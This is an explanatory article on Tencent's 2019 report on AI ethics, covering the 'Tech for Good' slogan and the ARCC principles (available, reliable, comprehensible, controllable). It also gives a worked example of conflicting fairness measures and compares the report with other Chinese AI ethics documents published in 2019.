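# Tencent's 2019 report on technology ethics in the intelligent era

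## What is the report, and why did Tencent publish it in 2019?

《智能时代的技术伦理观——重塑数字社会的信任》 ("Technology ethics in the intelligent era: rebuilding trust in the digital society") is a 2019 report on the ethics of artificial intelligence by two parts of the Chinese internet company Tencent: Tencent Research Institute, which studies policy and society, and Tencent AI Lab, which does technical research. They argue that AI needs ethical principles if people are to trust it, and that both individuals and society should benefit from it.

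Searches have not found the full Chinese text, its day of publication, its named authors or its length. What is known of its contents therefore comes from related documents, mainly Tencent Research Institute's *Tencent AI and ethics*, a set of English slides from April 2020. One slide is headed "Tech ethics for AI: rebuilding trust in digital society", which is nearly the same as the report's title, and lists three levels: trust in technology, the happiness of the individual, and the sustainability of society. The institute's web page on its AI principles and some articles by its dean provide more detail. All of these are Tencent's own texts, but the slides are later than the report, so some of their details may not have been in the 2019 version.

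### The company and its two research bodies

Tencent began in Shenzhen in November 1998 and listed its shares in Hong Kong in June 2004. Most people in China know it through its messaging services, QQ and WeChat. WeChat, including its international version, had about 1.2 billion monthly users in early 2020, according to Tencent (2020), the company's Chinese-language social responsibility report for 2019. Tencent also sells advertising, payment services and cloud computing, and is the world's biggest games company. At the end of 2019 it had 62,885 employees, more than 20,000 of them engineers.

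Si Xiao, a Tencent vice president and doctor of law who uses the name Jason Si in English, heads the research institute. According to *Jason 个人信息* (2026), a profile from the law faculty of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, he oversees Tencent's industry analysis and its policy research on the digital economy, the governance of platforms and frontier technology. In one typical study, the institute used data from Tencent and partners such as the delivery company Meituan and the ride-hailing company Didi to estimate the size of China's digital economy in 2018 at 29.9 trillion yuan, about a third of GDP.

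Tencent AI Lab has offices in Shenzhen and Seattle and works on computer vision, speech recognition, machine learning and natural language processing. According to Tencent Research Institute's 2020 slides, the lab had 70 research scientists and 300 engineers. Tencent has other units for medical AI, robotics, and image and face recognition. The report was published under the names of both the institute, whose staff write to regulators, and the lab, whose staff build AI systems. How they divided the writing is unknown.

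### From slogan to mission

The slogan behind the report, 科技向善 (roughly "technology towards good"), predates it. Tencent first translated the slogan as "Tech for Social Good" and later shortened this to "Tech for Good". Zhou Yu, an editor at the Chinese business site Huxiu, published the most detailed history of the slogan on 24 July 2019. Schneider's *Tencent Wants to be the Good Guy* provides an English translation of Zhou's article and an introduction. Zhou dated the slogan's first use inside the company to 2017, as does *Tech for Good*, Tencent Research Institute's page on the project. The page defines theslogan only vaguely, as developing and using technology "for a good rather than bad purpose".

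The project launched publicly on 20 January 2018 at T-Meet, an event in Beijing. The theme was "overload", and Zhang Zhidong, Tencent's former chief technology officer, spoke. Tencent's social responsibility report for 2018, *腾讯二十 向善而行* (2019) ("Tencent at twenty, moving towards good"), describes the project as a platform for dialogue, research and action on the social problems that technology brings. On 11 January 2019, the institute held its second annual meeting, titled "Relaunch", where the senior vice president Guo Kaitian spoke. According to Zhou, the slogan did not reach a large audience until then.

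The meaning of "Tech for Good" was still unsettled, and Zhou found two readings of it. Many people in the industry took it to mean philanthropy, and Tencent's founder and chief executive, Ma Huateng (known in English as Pony Ma), wrote about it in roughly that spirit for *The World in 2019*, a special issue of *The Economist*. The institute and several executives preferred what Zhou called self-examination, the view that technology has caused new troubles and that technology companies should deal with them. Zhou's examples include online rumours, information overload, price discrimination against loyal customers and jobs lost to AI.

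A company can use its technology for philanthropy without changing its ordinary products, as when Tencent's face recognition helped the police reunite more than 1,000 families with missing relatives. Self-examination starts with those products, so an ethics of AI follows much more naturally from that reading.

### Four words for AI

In late 2018 Ma proposed that AI should be available, reliable, comprehensible and controllable. In Chinese all four words begin with 可 (*ke*, "can" or "-able"), so the principles are nicknamed 四可, the "four ke". On its web page about the principles, Tencent Research Institute credits Si with translating and elaborating them as ARCC, which he wanted people to pronounce like "ark". He said that Noah's Ark preserved the fire of human civilisation, and that the healthy development of AI needs an "ethical ark" too.

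The name ARCC was in use before the 2019 report. *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* (2019), a global survey from July of that year, cites a 2018 text by Si for the ARCC principles. Si then presented them to an international audience in May 2019 in the World Economic Forum's *These rules could save humanity from the threat of rogue AI* (2019). Si (2019) also published a version of this article on the technology news site TechNode. The report therefore started from Tencent's existing principles rather than introducing them.

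In March 2019, between Ma's four words and Si's article, Ma took the subject to the National People's Congress, China's legislature, of which he was a deputy. He submitted a proposal on strengthening technology ethics and practising Tech for Good. This was a deputy's suggestion, which does not have the standing of a bill. Chen (2019), in *马化腾再谈“科技向善”*, a report for the news site Huanqiu, set out its three recommendations:

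- **Institutions.** The state should draw up ethical guidelines for new technologies. The authorities in charge of each industry should write theirs together with companies, academic bodies and the public, and should support self-regulation, meaning rules an industry sets for itself: ethics reviews, self-regulatory organisations, industry standards. Abroad, China should help to build a common ethical framework for AI research and use.
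- **Law.** Lawmakers should speed up their study of rules for new technology. For data, Ma wanted basic rules on collection, use and protection, and action against abuse. For AI, he wanted safety standards, measures against new kinds of crime, and "reasonable" rules for particular applications.
- **Education.** Schools and training programmes should teach technology ethics and digital literacy, innovators and ethicists should have a regular channel for talking to each other, and the state should support research across disciplines.

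Ma was therefore asking for regulation in which companies would play a large part. Under his first recommendation, they would help write the guidelines and do some of the checking themselves. A company that already had its own principles could offer them as a draft. This is an inference from the proposal, and Chen's article does not give it as Ma's motive, but it makes the sequence of events in 2019 easier to understand.

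The new corporate mission followed in stages, starting in May. At an AI summit in Dubai that ended on 1 May, the Tencent executive Lau (2019), in *Use of technology must be responsible, benefit the people*, was already presenting "AI for Good" as the application of Tencent's mission to AI. On 4 May Ma posted a note about the "new vision and mission" on his WeChat feed, which Zhou treats as the real announcement. Two days later, at a government-backed summit on digital China, Ma said he *hoped* Tech for Good would become Tencent's vision and mission. In late July the company's website still had the old text, in which Tencent aimed to be "the most respected Internet enterprise". The formal statement of company culture dates from 11 November 2019, Tencent's twenty-first anniversary. Its official English wording, as given in Tencent's *Driving Positive Change* (2020), is "Value for Users, Tech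 for Good".

The ethics report dates from the same months. It combines a slogan that Tencent was then adopting as its mission with principles that Ma had named the year before, to give a single account of what AI should do for people.

Ma returned to the theme on 29 August 2019, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. *AI Needs Global Control, Geopolitical Spats Must Be Overcome* (Qiu, 2019) reports that he called for an ethical bottom line and a code of self-discipline for the industry and its companies. His main plea, however, was for global governance at a time of trade disputes. He said that no country had all the resources and technology that a new industrial revolution required. He also promoted Tencent's medical imaging and an AI that could beat human players at its hit game *King of Glory*.

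### Why 2019?

Tencent says it published the report because digital technology does harm as well as good, and its makers should repair the harm. In its 2018 social responsibility report, the company named the digital divide, leaks of private data and false information as problems that had grown up along with the internet. In Tencent's view, internet companies had to change their growth model and aim for digital well-being, meaning people's welfare as affected by digital products. Ma said in his speech of 6 May that technology should solve the problems its own development brings.

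Si made the corresponding case for AI in his May article by listing things that had gone wrong. An app had labelled photographs of African Americans as gorillas, a face-recognition system had matched 28 members of the US Congress to wanted criminals, and a self-driving Uber had killed a pedestrian in Arizona. These are good reasons for wanting rules, but they are all American examples. Si did not mention the complaints Tencent faced in China, such as those about children who could not stop playing its games.

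Outside observers started from those same complaints. In 2018 Chinese regulators, worried about addiction, froze the approvals companies need to charge for a game, which badly hurt Tencent's earnings. Schneider wrote that after the freeze, Ma "caught the Corporate Social Responsibility bug". He saw no consumer revolt in China like the Western reaction against Facebook, and concluded that Tencent's efforts were focused "more on appeasing the government than the people". Zhou, writing for Chinese readers, also saw a strong element of government relations. He pointed out that on 12 June 2019 Si had argued for Tech for Good in *Study Times*, the newspaper of the Communist Party's Central Party School, which suggests that Si was addressing officials rather than WeChat users.

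The evidence that state pressure lay behind Tech for Good is circumstantial, since neither Schneider nor Zhou had a document or a source inside Tencent linking the freeze to the slogan. The freeze cannot have produced the slogan, which was already in use in 2017, before the freeze began, but it can explain why the slogan later became more important to the company. For more than a year, Tech for Good had been a project of a research institute that, in Zhou's judgment, was some way from the centre of the company. It became the chairman's cause, and then the company's mission, only after the state had shown how much of Tencent's income it could stop. Tencent was also open about the connection to games. In his letter opening the 2018 social responsibility report, Ma listed a parental-control service against gaming addiction among the company's good works.

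Tencent also had a commercial motive, which probably bears more directly on AI than the games affair does. On 30 September 2018 it reorganised around selling cloud computing and AI to industry and government, and by that autumn its system for reading medical scans was running in more than 100 of China's top-grade hospitals. Its social responsibility report for that year presented the new strategy and Tech for Good as the two great "upgrades" of its twentieth year. A hospital that uses software to look for cancer needs to trust the supplier more than someone downloading a game does. In the *Study Times* article, Si called Tech for Good an "unshirkable" responsibility of technology companies, and added that firms that looked for solutions to the problems of digital society would gain an advantage in the next round of competition.

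Si could have been sincere about the gorillas and the Uber car even if the freeze also focused the attention of Tencent's leadership. The trouble with regulators explains fairly well why the leadership adopted the language of responsibility when it did, but it poorly explains a report on AI ethics, because the regulators had punished the company for something else. Tencent's new business in hospitals and government offices, and an institute that had been working on AI ethics since at least 2018, better explain the report's subject.

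## What does the report argue about trust, fairness, accountability and life with machines?

The three levels on Tencent Research Institute's April 2020 slide outline the argument. Trust in technology should come from the ARCC principles and "multi-level governance". Individual happiness consists of digital well-being and personal development, which the slide equates with human-machine symbiosis (人机共生), the idea that AI should strengthen people's abilities rather than replace them. A sustainable society has inclusive AI and technology that serves the social good.

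The slide does not show how the levels fit together. Each probably supports the next. For example, a hospital will not use a system it distrusts, and a system cannot make people happier if nobody uses it. Most of the detail comes from Tencent Research Institute's undated web page on ARCC and from Si's May 2019 article for the World Economic Forum. The web page is probably older than the slides, because it shares phrases with Si's article that the slides lack. The 2019 report could have used either wording.

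### Why people distrust AI

Si wrote that people often trust strangers more than AI. They complain that self-driving cars are unsafe, that filters are unfair, that recommendation algorithms narrow their choices and that pricing bots charge them more. He traced this suspicion to an "information shortage", because most people either do not care about AI or know too little to understand it.

This is a poor diagnosis, and Si's article contains evidence against it. Besides the gorilla labels and the fatal Uber crash, he listed a risk-assessment tool in American courts that critics accused of racial bias, and lawsuits against Facebook over discriminatory advertising. Someone who knows about these cases has better grounds for distrust than someone who does not. Similarly, a customer who learns that an app's pricing bot charges loyal users more will rightly trust the app less. Good information should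 lead people to trust a system as much as its behavior warrants, which can mean trusting it less.

Ignorance can also lead people to trust AI too much. A patient who has never heard of AI misreading a scan, for example, may be too confident in its results. Wang and Liu, in *How is "Trust" Between Humans and Machines Possible?*, argue that what people call trust in AI is really reliance based on how they expect a system to perform. When people cannot see how the system works, or project feelings onto it, that reliance easily turns into a false sense of security.

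The World Economic Forum's own *Earning Digital Trust* (2022) instead attributes the loss of confidence to failures of the technology, in areas from AI to the security of personal data. In *What is digital trust in the intelligent age?*, Dobrygowski and Valkhof (2024) write that the people behind a technology "must choose to earn" trust. Some evidence also suggests that the Chinese public does care about the ethics of AI. In *Analysis on Measurement of Value Sensitivity with Artificial Intelligence Among Public*, Zhang, Zhou and Zheng measured which values people are most alert to in AI. Transparency came first, followed by algorithmic fairness, the protection of jobs and responsibility. Information security, which takes up much of Tencent's second principle, did not attract wide concern.

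ARCC does not depend on the view that ignorance alone explains distrust. Si proposed the rules to help developers "earn the trust they deserve", and most of the rules concern what developers build and how they test it, rather than how to inform the public.

### What the four principles require

"Available" means that AI should reach as many people as possible, including the elderly, the disabled and those in developing areas. Tencent has added features for disabled users to QQ, WeChat and its news app, which are examples of such access. The ARCC web page also lists human dignity, rights and freedoms, cultural diversity, symbiosis and algorithmic fairness under this heading. Si said that "an available AI is a fair AI", but access does not guarantee fairness. A bank could offer automated loans to everyone in a country and still treat some applicants unjustly.

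"Reliable" means that developers test a system before release, defend it against cyberattacks and protect personal data. Si's example was Tencent's Level 3 self-driving car, a type that drives itself in some conditions while a person stays ready to take over. Tencent drove its cars for more than a thousand kilometres on a closed site before it got a licence to test them on public roads in Shenzhen. Tencent's social responsibility report for 2019 gives the industry's view that it would take at least 17.7 billion kilometres of test data to show that a self-driving system is safe, which is why Tencent was building a simulator. The principle includes no such figure, only a call for enough testing to support "reasonable expectations of performance".

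The report argues that companies should obey privacy rules, prevent the abuse of data and practise privacy by design, which means building protection into a product from the start. Tencent's version includes a privacy risk assessment before each launch and buttons that let users control their data.

The wording of the same principle differs between the two versions of ARCC. The web page and Si's article call for digital, physical and *political* security, but the 2020 slides replace "political" with "social". Tencent has not explained the change. The original three categories probably came from abroad. DigiChina's *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy* describes a February 2018 report by Oxford, Cambridge, OpenAI and other institutions that divided the dangers of AI into the same three kinds. There, political security concerns things like propaganda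 and surveillance. In Chinese official language, however, the phrase refers first to the security of Communist Party rule, so a foreign reader could easily have thought Tencent was promising AI that protects the Party. "Social" avoids this reading, but it is vaguer and no longer clearly covers the use of AI to manipulate or watch citizens.

The "comprehensible" principle addresses the black-box problem. A deep neural network passes its input through many hidden layers, and even its developers often cannot say why it produced a particular output. Si warned that it might take years to find the fault after a car crash. The report therefore calls for research into explainable models. It also gives users a right that the institute calls informational self-determination. Under this right, companies should tell users what a system is for, how it works, what its limits are and what effects it has.

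"Controllable" means that people stay in charge. Developers should keep AI from endangering individuals or humanity, make sure that its benefits "substantially outweigh the controllable risks", take precautions, and define the limits of its use. Neither version names a use that falls outside those limits. Weighing the benefits only against "controllable" risks also leaves out the risks that nobody can control, which matter most. Si's article has better wording because it compares the benefits with the "potential" risks.

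### Fairness

To make algorithms fair, the institute wants them to be reasonable and their data to be accurate, up to date, complete, relevant, unbiased and representative. A face-recognition system trained mostly on pale faces, for example, will make more mistakes with dark ones, and better data should help. It also wants developers to take technical measures to "identify, solve and eliminate bias". Possible checks include impact assessments, algorithm audits and ethical review.

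All this should happen early, through ethics by design, which extends privacy by design to other ethical problems so that engineers deal with them while building a system. On the web page, the phrase applies only to fairness. By 2020 the institute had devoted a slide to it, which adds digital well-being, personal rights and informational self-determination, and recommends methods such as federated learning. In federated learning, many devices or organisations train a shared model without handing over their raw data. This helps protect privacy but can make a fairness audit harder, because no one holds all the records in one place.

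These are sensible demands, and they would catch many real faults. But "eliminate bias" is incomplete as an instruction, because a system can be fair by one reasonable measure and unfair by another even when the data are perfect. Suppose that a bank uses a test to predict which borrowers will default, and that it lends to two groups of 100 people:

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers who will default | 50 | 20 |
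| Borrowers who will repay | 50 | 80 |
| Defaulters the test flags | 40 | 16 |
| Good borrowers the test flags | 10 | 4 |
| Share of defaulters caught | 80% | 80% |
| Share of flags that are correct | 80% | 80% |
| Share of good borrowers wrongly flagged | 20% | 5% |

The bank can truthfully say that the test treats both groups alike, because it catches the same share of defaulters in each and its flags are equally likely to be correct. But a good borrower in the first group could still fairly object that she is four times as likely as one in the second to lose her loan by mistake.

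The conflict does not come from the particular numbers. Let *p* be the share of a group who default, *c* the share of defaulters the test catches, and *r* the share of flags that are correct. The share of good borrowers wrongly flagged is then

*c* × (1 − *r*)/*r* × *p*/(1 − *p*).

If *c* and *r* are the same for both groups but *p* differs, the result must differ, unless the test catches nobody or never raises a false alarm. The bank could insist on equal rates of wrongful flags instead, but it would have to give up something else. If it kept catching 80% of defaulters and let wrongful flags in the second group rise to 20%, it would flag 16 defaulters and 16 good borrowers there, so only half of its flags in that group would be right.

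With greater accuracy, far fewer people suffer. If *c* and *r* are both 95%, wrongful flags fall to 5% in the first group and 1.25% in the second, but the ratio between the groups is still four to one. Representative data cannot remove the conflict, because the example already assumes a correct count of defaulters. Somebody has to decide which kind of equality matters most for loans, and the answer may be different for cancer screening.

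The American court tool on Si's list caused an argument of this kind. Journalists at ProPublica found that it wrongly rated Black defendants as likely reoffenders far more often than white ones. The company that made it replied that the scores predicted reoffending about equally well for both groups. Tencent's principles leave room for a decision between such measures, since they call for guidelines on bias and for impact assessments. But a useful guideline would have to name its measure of fairness, and the institute's documents do not name one.

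### Accountability

A good borrower whom the bank turns down cannot see any of these percentages. She knows about only her own refusal. To show that her group fares worse than another, she would need both groups' records. How much the bank must reveal, and to whom, therefore matters a great deal.

The institute proposes differential transparency, which means giving users, regulators and others different amounts and kinds of information. Users may not care about the algorithm behind a product, Si wrote, but regulators need detailed technical knowledge of it. Users should get an explanation they can follow. There is a good case for this, since our borrower would learn nothing from source code, and publishing it might help fraudsters cheat the test. But the web page also lists intellectual property as a consideration, which gives a company a reason to reveal less than it could. In the slides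 the institute added data privacy and safety to the list, and changed the name to "differential *and reasonable*" transparency. In both versions explanations are due only "where appropriate", but the institute doesn't settle who decides that, and the borrower is not much better off if the company does.

Si wrote in his article that AI development "should not be a secret undertaking by commercial companies". He wanted the public to take part and companies to be obliged to inform their customers. The institute's list of ways to take part is milder, consisting of feedback, choice and control for users.

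The report gives individuals the right to challenge decisions that an AI system makes or assists in making, and the right to get relief if AI harms them. The word "assists" is well chosen, because without it a bank could avoid a challenge by having a clerk approve whatever the computer recommends. In 2020 the institute extended the first right from decisions to "actions and decisions", which would more clearly cover a self-driving car or a robot.

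The slides also add the line "Human takes responsibility for AI" under "controllable". A Tencent executive who spoke at the Dubai summit, probably Lau, had already written in a 2019 article for 环球网 (Huanqiu) that controllable AI meant settling who is responsible for the decisions AI makes. The 2019 report may therefore have included the idea, even though the English web page did not.

The line is still too short to settle which "human" is responsible. After a fatal crash, the word could mean the person in the driver's seat, the engineers, the managers who approved the test or the company as a whole. Wang and Liu describe how a broken chain of responsibility leaves a "responsibility gap", in which a machine that cannot be a moral agent has done harm and no person is clearly responsible for it. They propose "meaningful human control", under which a system must respond to human values and moral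 reasons, and its actions must be traceable to particular people. Tencent's line shares the aim of tracing actions to people but includes no method for doing so.

Tencent did not expect ethics to do all this work alone. "Ethics is just the beginning," according to the web page, which calls for a range of rules:

- **Light-touch rules**: social conventions, moral rules and self-regulation. Si put ARCC here, alongside the AI principles of companies such as Google and Microsoft.
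- **Mandatory rules**: standards and regulations. His example was the laws on self-driving cars that many countries were then writing.
- **Criminal law**, to punish people who use AI maliciously.
- **International law**, such as the treaty on lethal autonomous weapons that some scholars wanted the United Nations to adopt.

The range is a useful corrective to the idea that a company's principles are enough. Under self-regulation alone, the borrower's right to challenge her refusal would last only as long as the bank chose to honour it. The order of the range can mislead, however, because international law is at the far end but binds only the states that accept it, and enforcement is often weak. The list also omits civil liability, the law under which an injured person normally sues for compensation, which is surprising in a scheme meant to give victims relief.

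### Life with machines

The institute argues that AI "can and should enhance human wisdom and creativity", so people do not have to choose between humans and AI. Si's example was Miying, Tencent's system for reading medical scans. It picks out high-risk cases and passes them to specialists, so doctors spend less time looking at scans and more time with patients.

This is a fair description of what happens to a task, but it does not show what happens to jobs. If Miying lets a radiologist read twice as many scans, a hospital with long queues may treat more people, while one with a tight budget may employ fewer radiologists, and both could call this symbiosis. Si mentioned in passing that some researchers feared higher unemployment, but none of the four principles deals with jobs, wages or retraining. Zhang and colleagues found that protecting jobs ranked third among the public's concerns. The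 institute has since paid more attention to the subject. At a forum it organised with the University of Hong Kong in May 2026, speakers discussed how AI was reshaping employment, according to the HKU Faculty of Law (2026).

Digital well-being is easier to examine, because Tencent has published figures for its games. In two of them, a card game and a Chinese chess game, it introduced a "gentleman's agreement" that gently limits how long people play. By September 2019 the system had served 27.5 million players, and the number playing for more than three hours at a stretch had fallen from 300,000 to 130,000. Tencent did not give figures for similar players without the agreement, so some of the fall may have had other causes. Still, it was willing to measure a reduction in long sessions, even though games companies usually want to keep people playing.

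Tencent forces children to limit their playing time. It checks players' identities against police records, uses face recognition in some cases, and cuts off under-age accounts when their time is up. It says these limits protect 5.6 million young users a day. Two of the institute's aims conflict here, because protecting children from overuse requires Tencent to collect more sensitive data about its players. Most parents would probably accept that trade-off, but the principles contain no guidance on how to make it.

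The third level, a sustainable society, is the least developed. Tencent Research Institute explains Tech for Good as using new technology to benefit "most people" while preventing its misuse. In the 环球网 article, the Dubai speaker was more ambitious, tying AI to the United Nations' 17 goals for sustainable development, naming hunger, health care and the preservation of languages among the priorities, and wanting no one to fall behind. These are different standards. A new app that serves 95% of a city's residents benefits most people, but it leaves the other 5% behind if they can no longer see a doctor without it.

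The institute also considered artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people across most kinds of thinking, and artificial superintelligence (ASI), which would surpass them. Both versions of ARCC call for precautions to ensure that any AGI or ASI "serves the interests of humanity". It was unusual for a consumer internet company to include this in 2019. But the clause does not specify whose interests count when people disagree, how to test such a system, or when a developer should stop. Si did not want fears of human extinction to hold back the pursuit of "a better future with new technologies". In the 2020 slides, "multi-tasks and AGI" also appears on a page about what AI can do and its next step, with no mention of precautions.

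## How did it compare with other Chinese AI ethics documents of that year?

Tencent's report was one of at least five Chinese documents on AI ethics that appeared within about six weeks in 2019. A research institute in Beijing released the first on 25 May, an industry alliance and a committee of government advisers soon followed, and the face-recognition company Megvii published its principles on 8 July. Tencent's report probably came out the same day. *Ethical Principles and Governance Technology Development of AI in China* (Wu, Huang and Gong, 2020) gives that date, although it could be the date of the web page rather than the report.

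If so, Tencent could have read the three earlier texts before it published. Ma had chosen ARCC's four words in 2018, so they cannot have come from those texts, but two of them, "reliable" and "controllable", were already in official use. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a plan for AI. *Lofty Principles, Conflicting Interests* (Arcesati, 2021) quotes the plan as aiming to "ensure the safe, reliable and controllable development of AI".

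### An institute, an alliance and a committee

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), backed by the science ministry and the city government, released the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2019). Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences led the drafting. Seven of the fifteen principles are for developers. They include respect for privacy and dignity, control of risks, and "ethical design", which asks engineers to make systems "as fair as possible" and easier to explain, trace and audit. Three principles on use cover competent users, informed consent and training. The other five, on governance, include calls for caution about applications that could eliminate many jobs and for research on the risks of AGI and superintelligence.

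Tencent may have endorsed the Beijing AI Principles only as a member of an industry alliance called AITISA. According to TechNode's *Beijing AI principles a step in the right direction* (2019), Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent all endorsed the principles. But the drafters' own list of endorsers names AITISA, universities and state research institutes, and no individual companies. Arcesati counts all three companies among AITISA's members.

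The AIIA released a draft Joint Pledge on self-discipline on 31 May and took comments until 30 June. A think tank under the industry ministry had led the founding of the alliance in 2017, and Tencent was one of 29 vice-chairs of its council, along with Baidu and Alibaba. According to New America's *Translation* (2019), the draft was meant for companies, universities and institutes to sign. Signatories would carry out ethics reviews, keep testing their algorithms for discrimination, and make sure people could promptly take over a system that went wrong. They would settle everyone's duties in advance so that responsibility for any harm was clear, and look for ways to insure against it. They would also help retrain workers whose jobs AI had replaced.

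In an essay for the British innovation foundation Nesta, Danit Gal considers the joint pledge's article on ethics reviews and industry supervision unique among the world's AI principles. She thinks it would bring much stronger oversight than usual if the pledge "materialises". ARCC also mentions ethical review, but only as one of several "potential mechanisms" against bias.

The committee of government advisers, which the science ministry had set up in March, published eight principles for "responsible AI" on 17 June. New America's *Translation* (2019) lists the committee's seven members, five academics and one executive each from Megvii and the online retailer JD.com; Tencent had no seat. According to DigiChina's *Translation* (2019), the committee asked everyone involved in developing AI to make AI that fits human values, treat people fairly, spread the benefits widely, protect privacy,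 keep systems safe and under control, accept their share of responsibility, and cooperate across disciplines and borders. The eighth principle, "agile governance", means improving the rules as the technology develops. The committee attached no penalties to the principles, but in 2021 Arcesati still regarded them as the most official statement of China's approach to AI ethics.

These documents have much in common partly because some of the same people worked on them. Zeng led the drafting of the Beijing principles and then sat on the government committee. Yin Qi, a founder of Megvii, also sat on the committee, and his company published its own principles three weeks after the committee did. So the similarities are weaker evidence of a national consensus than they would be if the groups had worked independently.

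### Baidu and Megvii

Baidu, which runs China's best-known search engine, had AI principles before Tencent did. Its chief executive, Robin Li, discussed them at a conference in Guizhou on 26 May 2018. A much later company announcement, reposted by the Austrian site finanzen.at, lists four: AI should be safe and controllable ("the highest principle"), give people more equal access to technology, help them learn and grow instead of surpassing or replacing them, and bring them more freedom and possibilities. Li may have worded them differently in 2018. In March 2019, the month of Ma's proposal to the legislature, Li also called for government-led research on AI ethics, according to Xinhua's *Baidu CEO wants ethics research in AI strengthened* (2019).

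TechNode complained in June 2019 that neither Baidu nor Tencent had published its principles, and that few people outside China knew of them. This was a little unfair to Tencent, since Si's English article had come out the month before. But TechNode called a speech Si gave in December 2018 the most comprehensive public discussion of AI principles from China, though still too short on detail to persuade a sceptic. Arcesati likewise judged ARCC the most detailed set of principles from any Chinese company, though its main competition, Baidu's principles, was only four sentences long.

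The six headings in Megvii's document are integrity, human oversight, technical robustness, fairness, accountability, and data protection. Megvii (2019) promised not to "weaponize" its technologies, to minimise systematic bias, and to acknowledge and correct errors promptly. It also did the most to set up enforcement of its principles. Before its planned share listing in Hong Kong, it created an ethics committee that would brief the board, as Dai reported in *China facial recognition unicorn Megvii pledges to guard against weaponisation of AI*. Arcesati adds that Megvii had a code of conduct for employees, a protocol for customers and a whistleblowing procedure.

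None of this proved that Megvii behaved well. One foreign expert whom the company listed as a committee member said he had never joined. In April 2019 *The New York Times* had reported that Megvii was involved in developing software to recognise ethnic minorities, and in October the US government put the company on a trade blacklist. Megvii said it could not prevent others from misusing its products. Arcesati also found that the camera maker Uniview, when asked about software for tracking Uighurs, replied that it used an ethics code and an ethics panel to pursue "tech for social good", which was almost exactly Tencent's slogan.

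### The documents side by side

None of the six texts is legally binding, so the second column of the table lists each text's intended audience. The Tencent entries come from the two versions of ARCC.

| Document | Who is bound (none by law) | Fairness | Explanation | Responsibility | Long-term AI | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing AI Principles, May 2019 | Developers, users, those who govern AI | "As fair as possible" | Improve transparency and explainability | Developers should reduce risks; systems should be traceable | Research on risks of AGI and superintelligence | More detailed guidelines for each field |
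| Joint Pledge, draft, May 2019 | Organisations that sign | Avoid bias; keep testing algorithms | Be able to describe and reproduce decisions | Identify the responsible party promptly; develop insurance | Research on AI risks in general | Ethics reviews; industry supervision |
| Expert committee, June 2019 | Everyone involved in developing AI | Eliminate bias | Keep improving transparency | Clear duties for developers, users and beneficiaries | Anticipate risks of more advanced AI | An accountability mechanism, not described |
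| Baidu, 2018 | Baidu | More equal access | Nothing | Nothing | AI should not surpass or replace people | Nothing |
| Megvii, July 2019 | Megvii; a "reference" for others | Minimise systematic bias | Systems open to audit | Acknowledge and correct errors | Nothing | Ethics committee advising the board |
| Tencent, July 2019 | AI developers in general | Identify and eliminate bias | "Where appropriate", and different for each audience | Right to challenge decisions and get relief | AGI and superintelligence should serve humanity | Self-regulation, then standards and laws made by others |

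Much of Tencent's report overlaps with the other documents, nearly all of which include privacy, safety and human control. Its "ethics by design" closely resembles the ethical design in the Beijing principles, and other groups had ideas similar to its human-machine symbiosis. Zeng's drafting group wrote of "Optimizing Symbiosis", which he explained to Gal using the Chinese philosophical idea of harmony, in which living things evolve together rather than compete. The expert committee wrote of human-machine harmony. Tencent's version is less philosophical and closer to Baidu's, since both companies chiefly meant that AI should make people more capable.

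Other documents shared the long-term outlook of the Beijing principles, although Gal considered it unique in the world. Tencent's principles also cover AGI and superintelligence, and the American laboratory OpenAI had published a charter about AGI in April 2018, in English and Chinese.

Tencent stands out more for the rights it gives to individuals. The expert committee recognised a right to know and a right to choose, and the Beijing principles include ways for people to withdraw their data. But only Tencent's principles give someone the right to challenge a decision made with AI. Tencent probably drew on European law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018, lets people contest some automated decisions, and "informational self-determination" is a term from German constitutional law.

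The Joint Pledge is stricter than ARCC in another way. A bank that signed it would have to be able to reconstruct exactly how its system had refused a loan, including what the system's developers had intended. Under ARCC, the bank would owe an explanation only "where appropriate". However, the pledge does not require the bank to show the borrower the reconstruction, or give her a right to contest the refusal. She would be best off with both documents, since a right to challenge a decision is of little use if the bank cannot establish how it was made.

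Neither version of ARCC mentions monopolies over data or platforms, which the Beijing principles, the Joint Pledge and the committee's principles all warn against. Tencent, which owns one of the largest platforms in the world, had an obvious reason to avoid the subject. Baidu and Megvii avoided it too. ARCC also omits employment, which the Beijing principles and the pledge both include. The unsigned legal guidelines that came out just before the Shanghai conference in August, which CSET has published in English as *WAIC Artificial Intelligence Security and Rule of Law Guidelines*, include it as well.

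### Was the attention to individual happiness unusual?

Well-being was a common theme. The expert committee wanted AI to enhance "the common well-being of humanity", Zeng's group wrote of the well-being of society and ecology, and Megvii hoped to increase the "wellness of the society". The Joint Pledge has an article about people's livelihood and well-being. Most of these phrases refer to a large group, whereas Tencent made individual happiness one of its three levels. Baidu came closest when it wrote about helping people learn and grow.

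Digital well-being covers both access to technology and overuse of it. The committee also wanted to erase the digital divide, and the Beijing principles give special attention to people whom developers easily overlook, but none of the other documents deals with people who cannot put down a game or a phone. The closest match is a Beijing principle that calls for training to help people adapt to AI "in psychological, emotional and technical aspects". Tencent instead changes the product by limiting how long people can play.

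Tencent's emphasis on individual happiness therefore seems to have been unusual among Chinese AI principles, if the 2019 report contained it. The heading "individual happiness" is known only from the 2020 slides, but Tencent had already made digital well-being a goal in its social responsibility report for 2018. The difference probably has more to do with Tencent's business than with its philosophy. Tencent made games and social apps, whereas BAAI had no such products and Megvii sold face recognition, so neither had much reason to think about screen time.

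### How scholars have read these texts

Scholars have paid Tencent's report little attention. Wu and colleagues mention it in one sentence, together with ARCC, as an example of how China's large technology companies have taken part in the debate. Their survey is more useful on what the principles have in common. BAAI researchers had collected more than 20 sets of principles from around the world and looked for shared terms, which Wu and colleagues summarize as privacy, safety, transparency, accountability and fairness. They write that researchers, practitioners and regulators widely accept these five. Wu's co-author Huang was a member of the government committee, so he was partly assessing his own work.

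Tencent's principles cover all five, though accountability only thinly. But the survey also shows how little such agreement settles. For fairness, Wu and colleagues describe four definitions that engineers use:

- The system ignores protected characteristics such as race and sex.
- It produces equal rates of some outcome across groups.
- It treats similar individuals alike.
- It would have made the same decision about a person if he or she had belonged to another group.

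They report that nobody agrees on which measure of fairness is best and that some are incompatible, as with the bank's two groups of borrowers. None of the Chinese documents specifies one, so Tencent's omission was normal for 2019.

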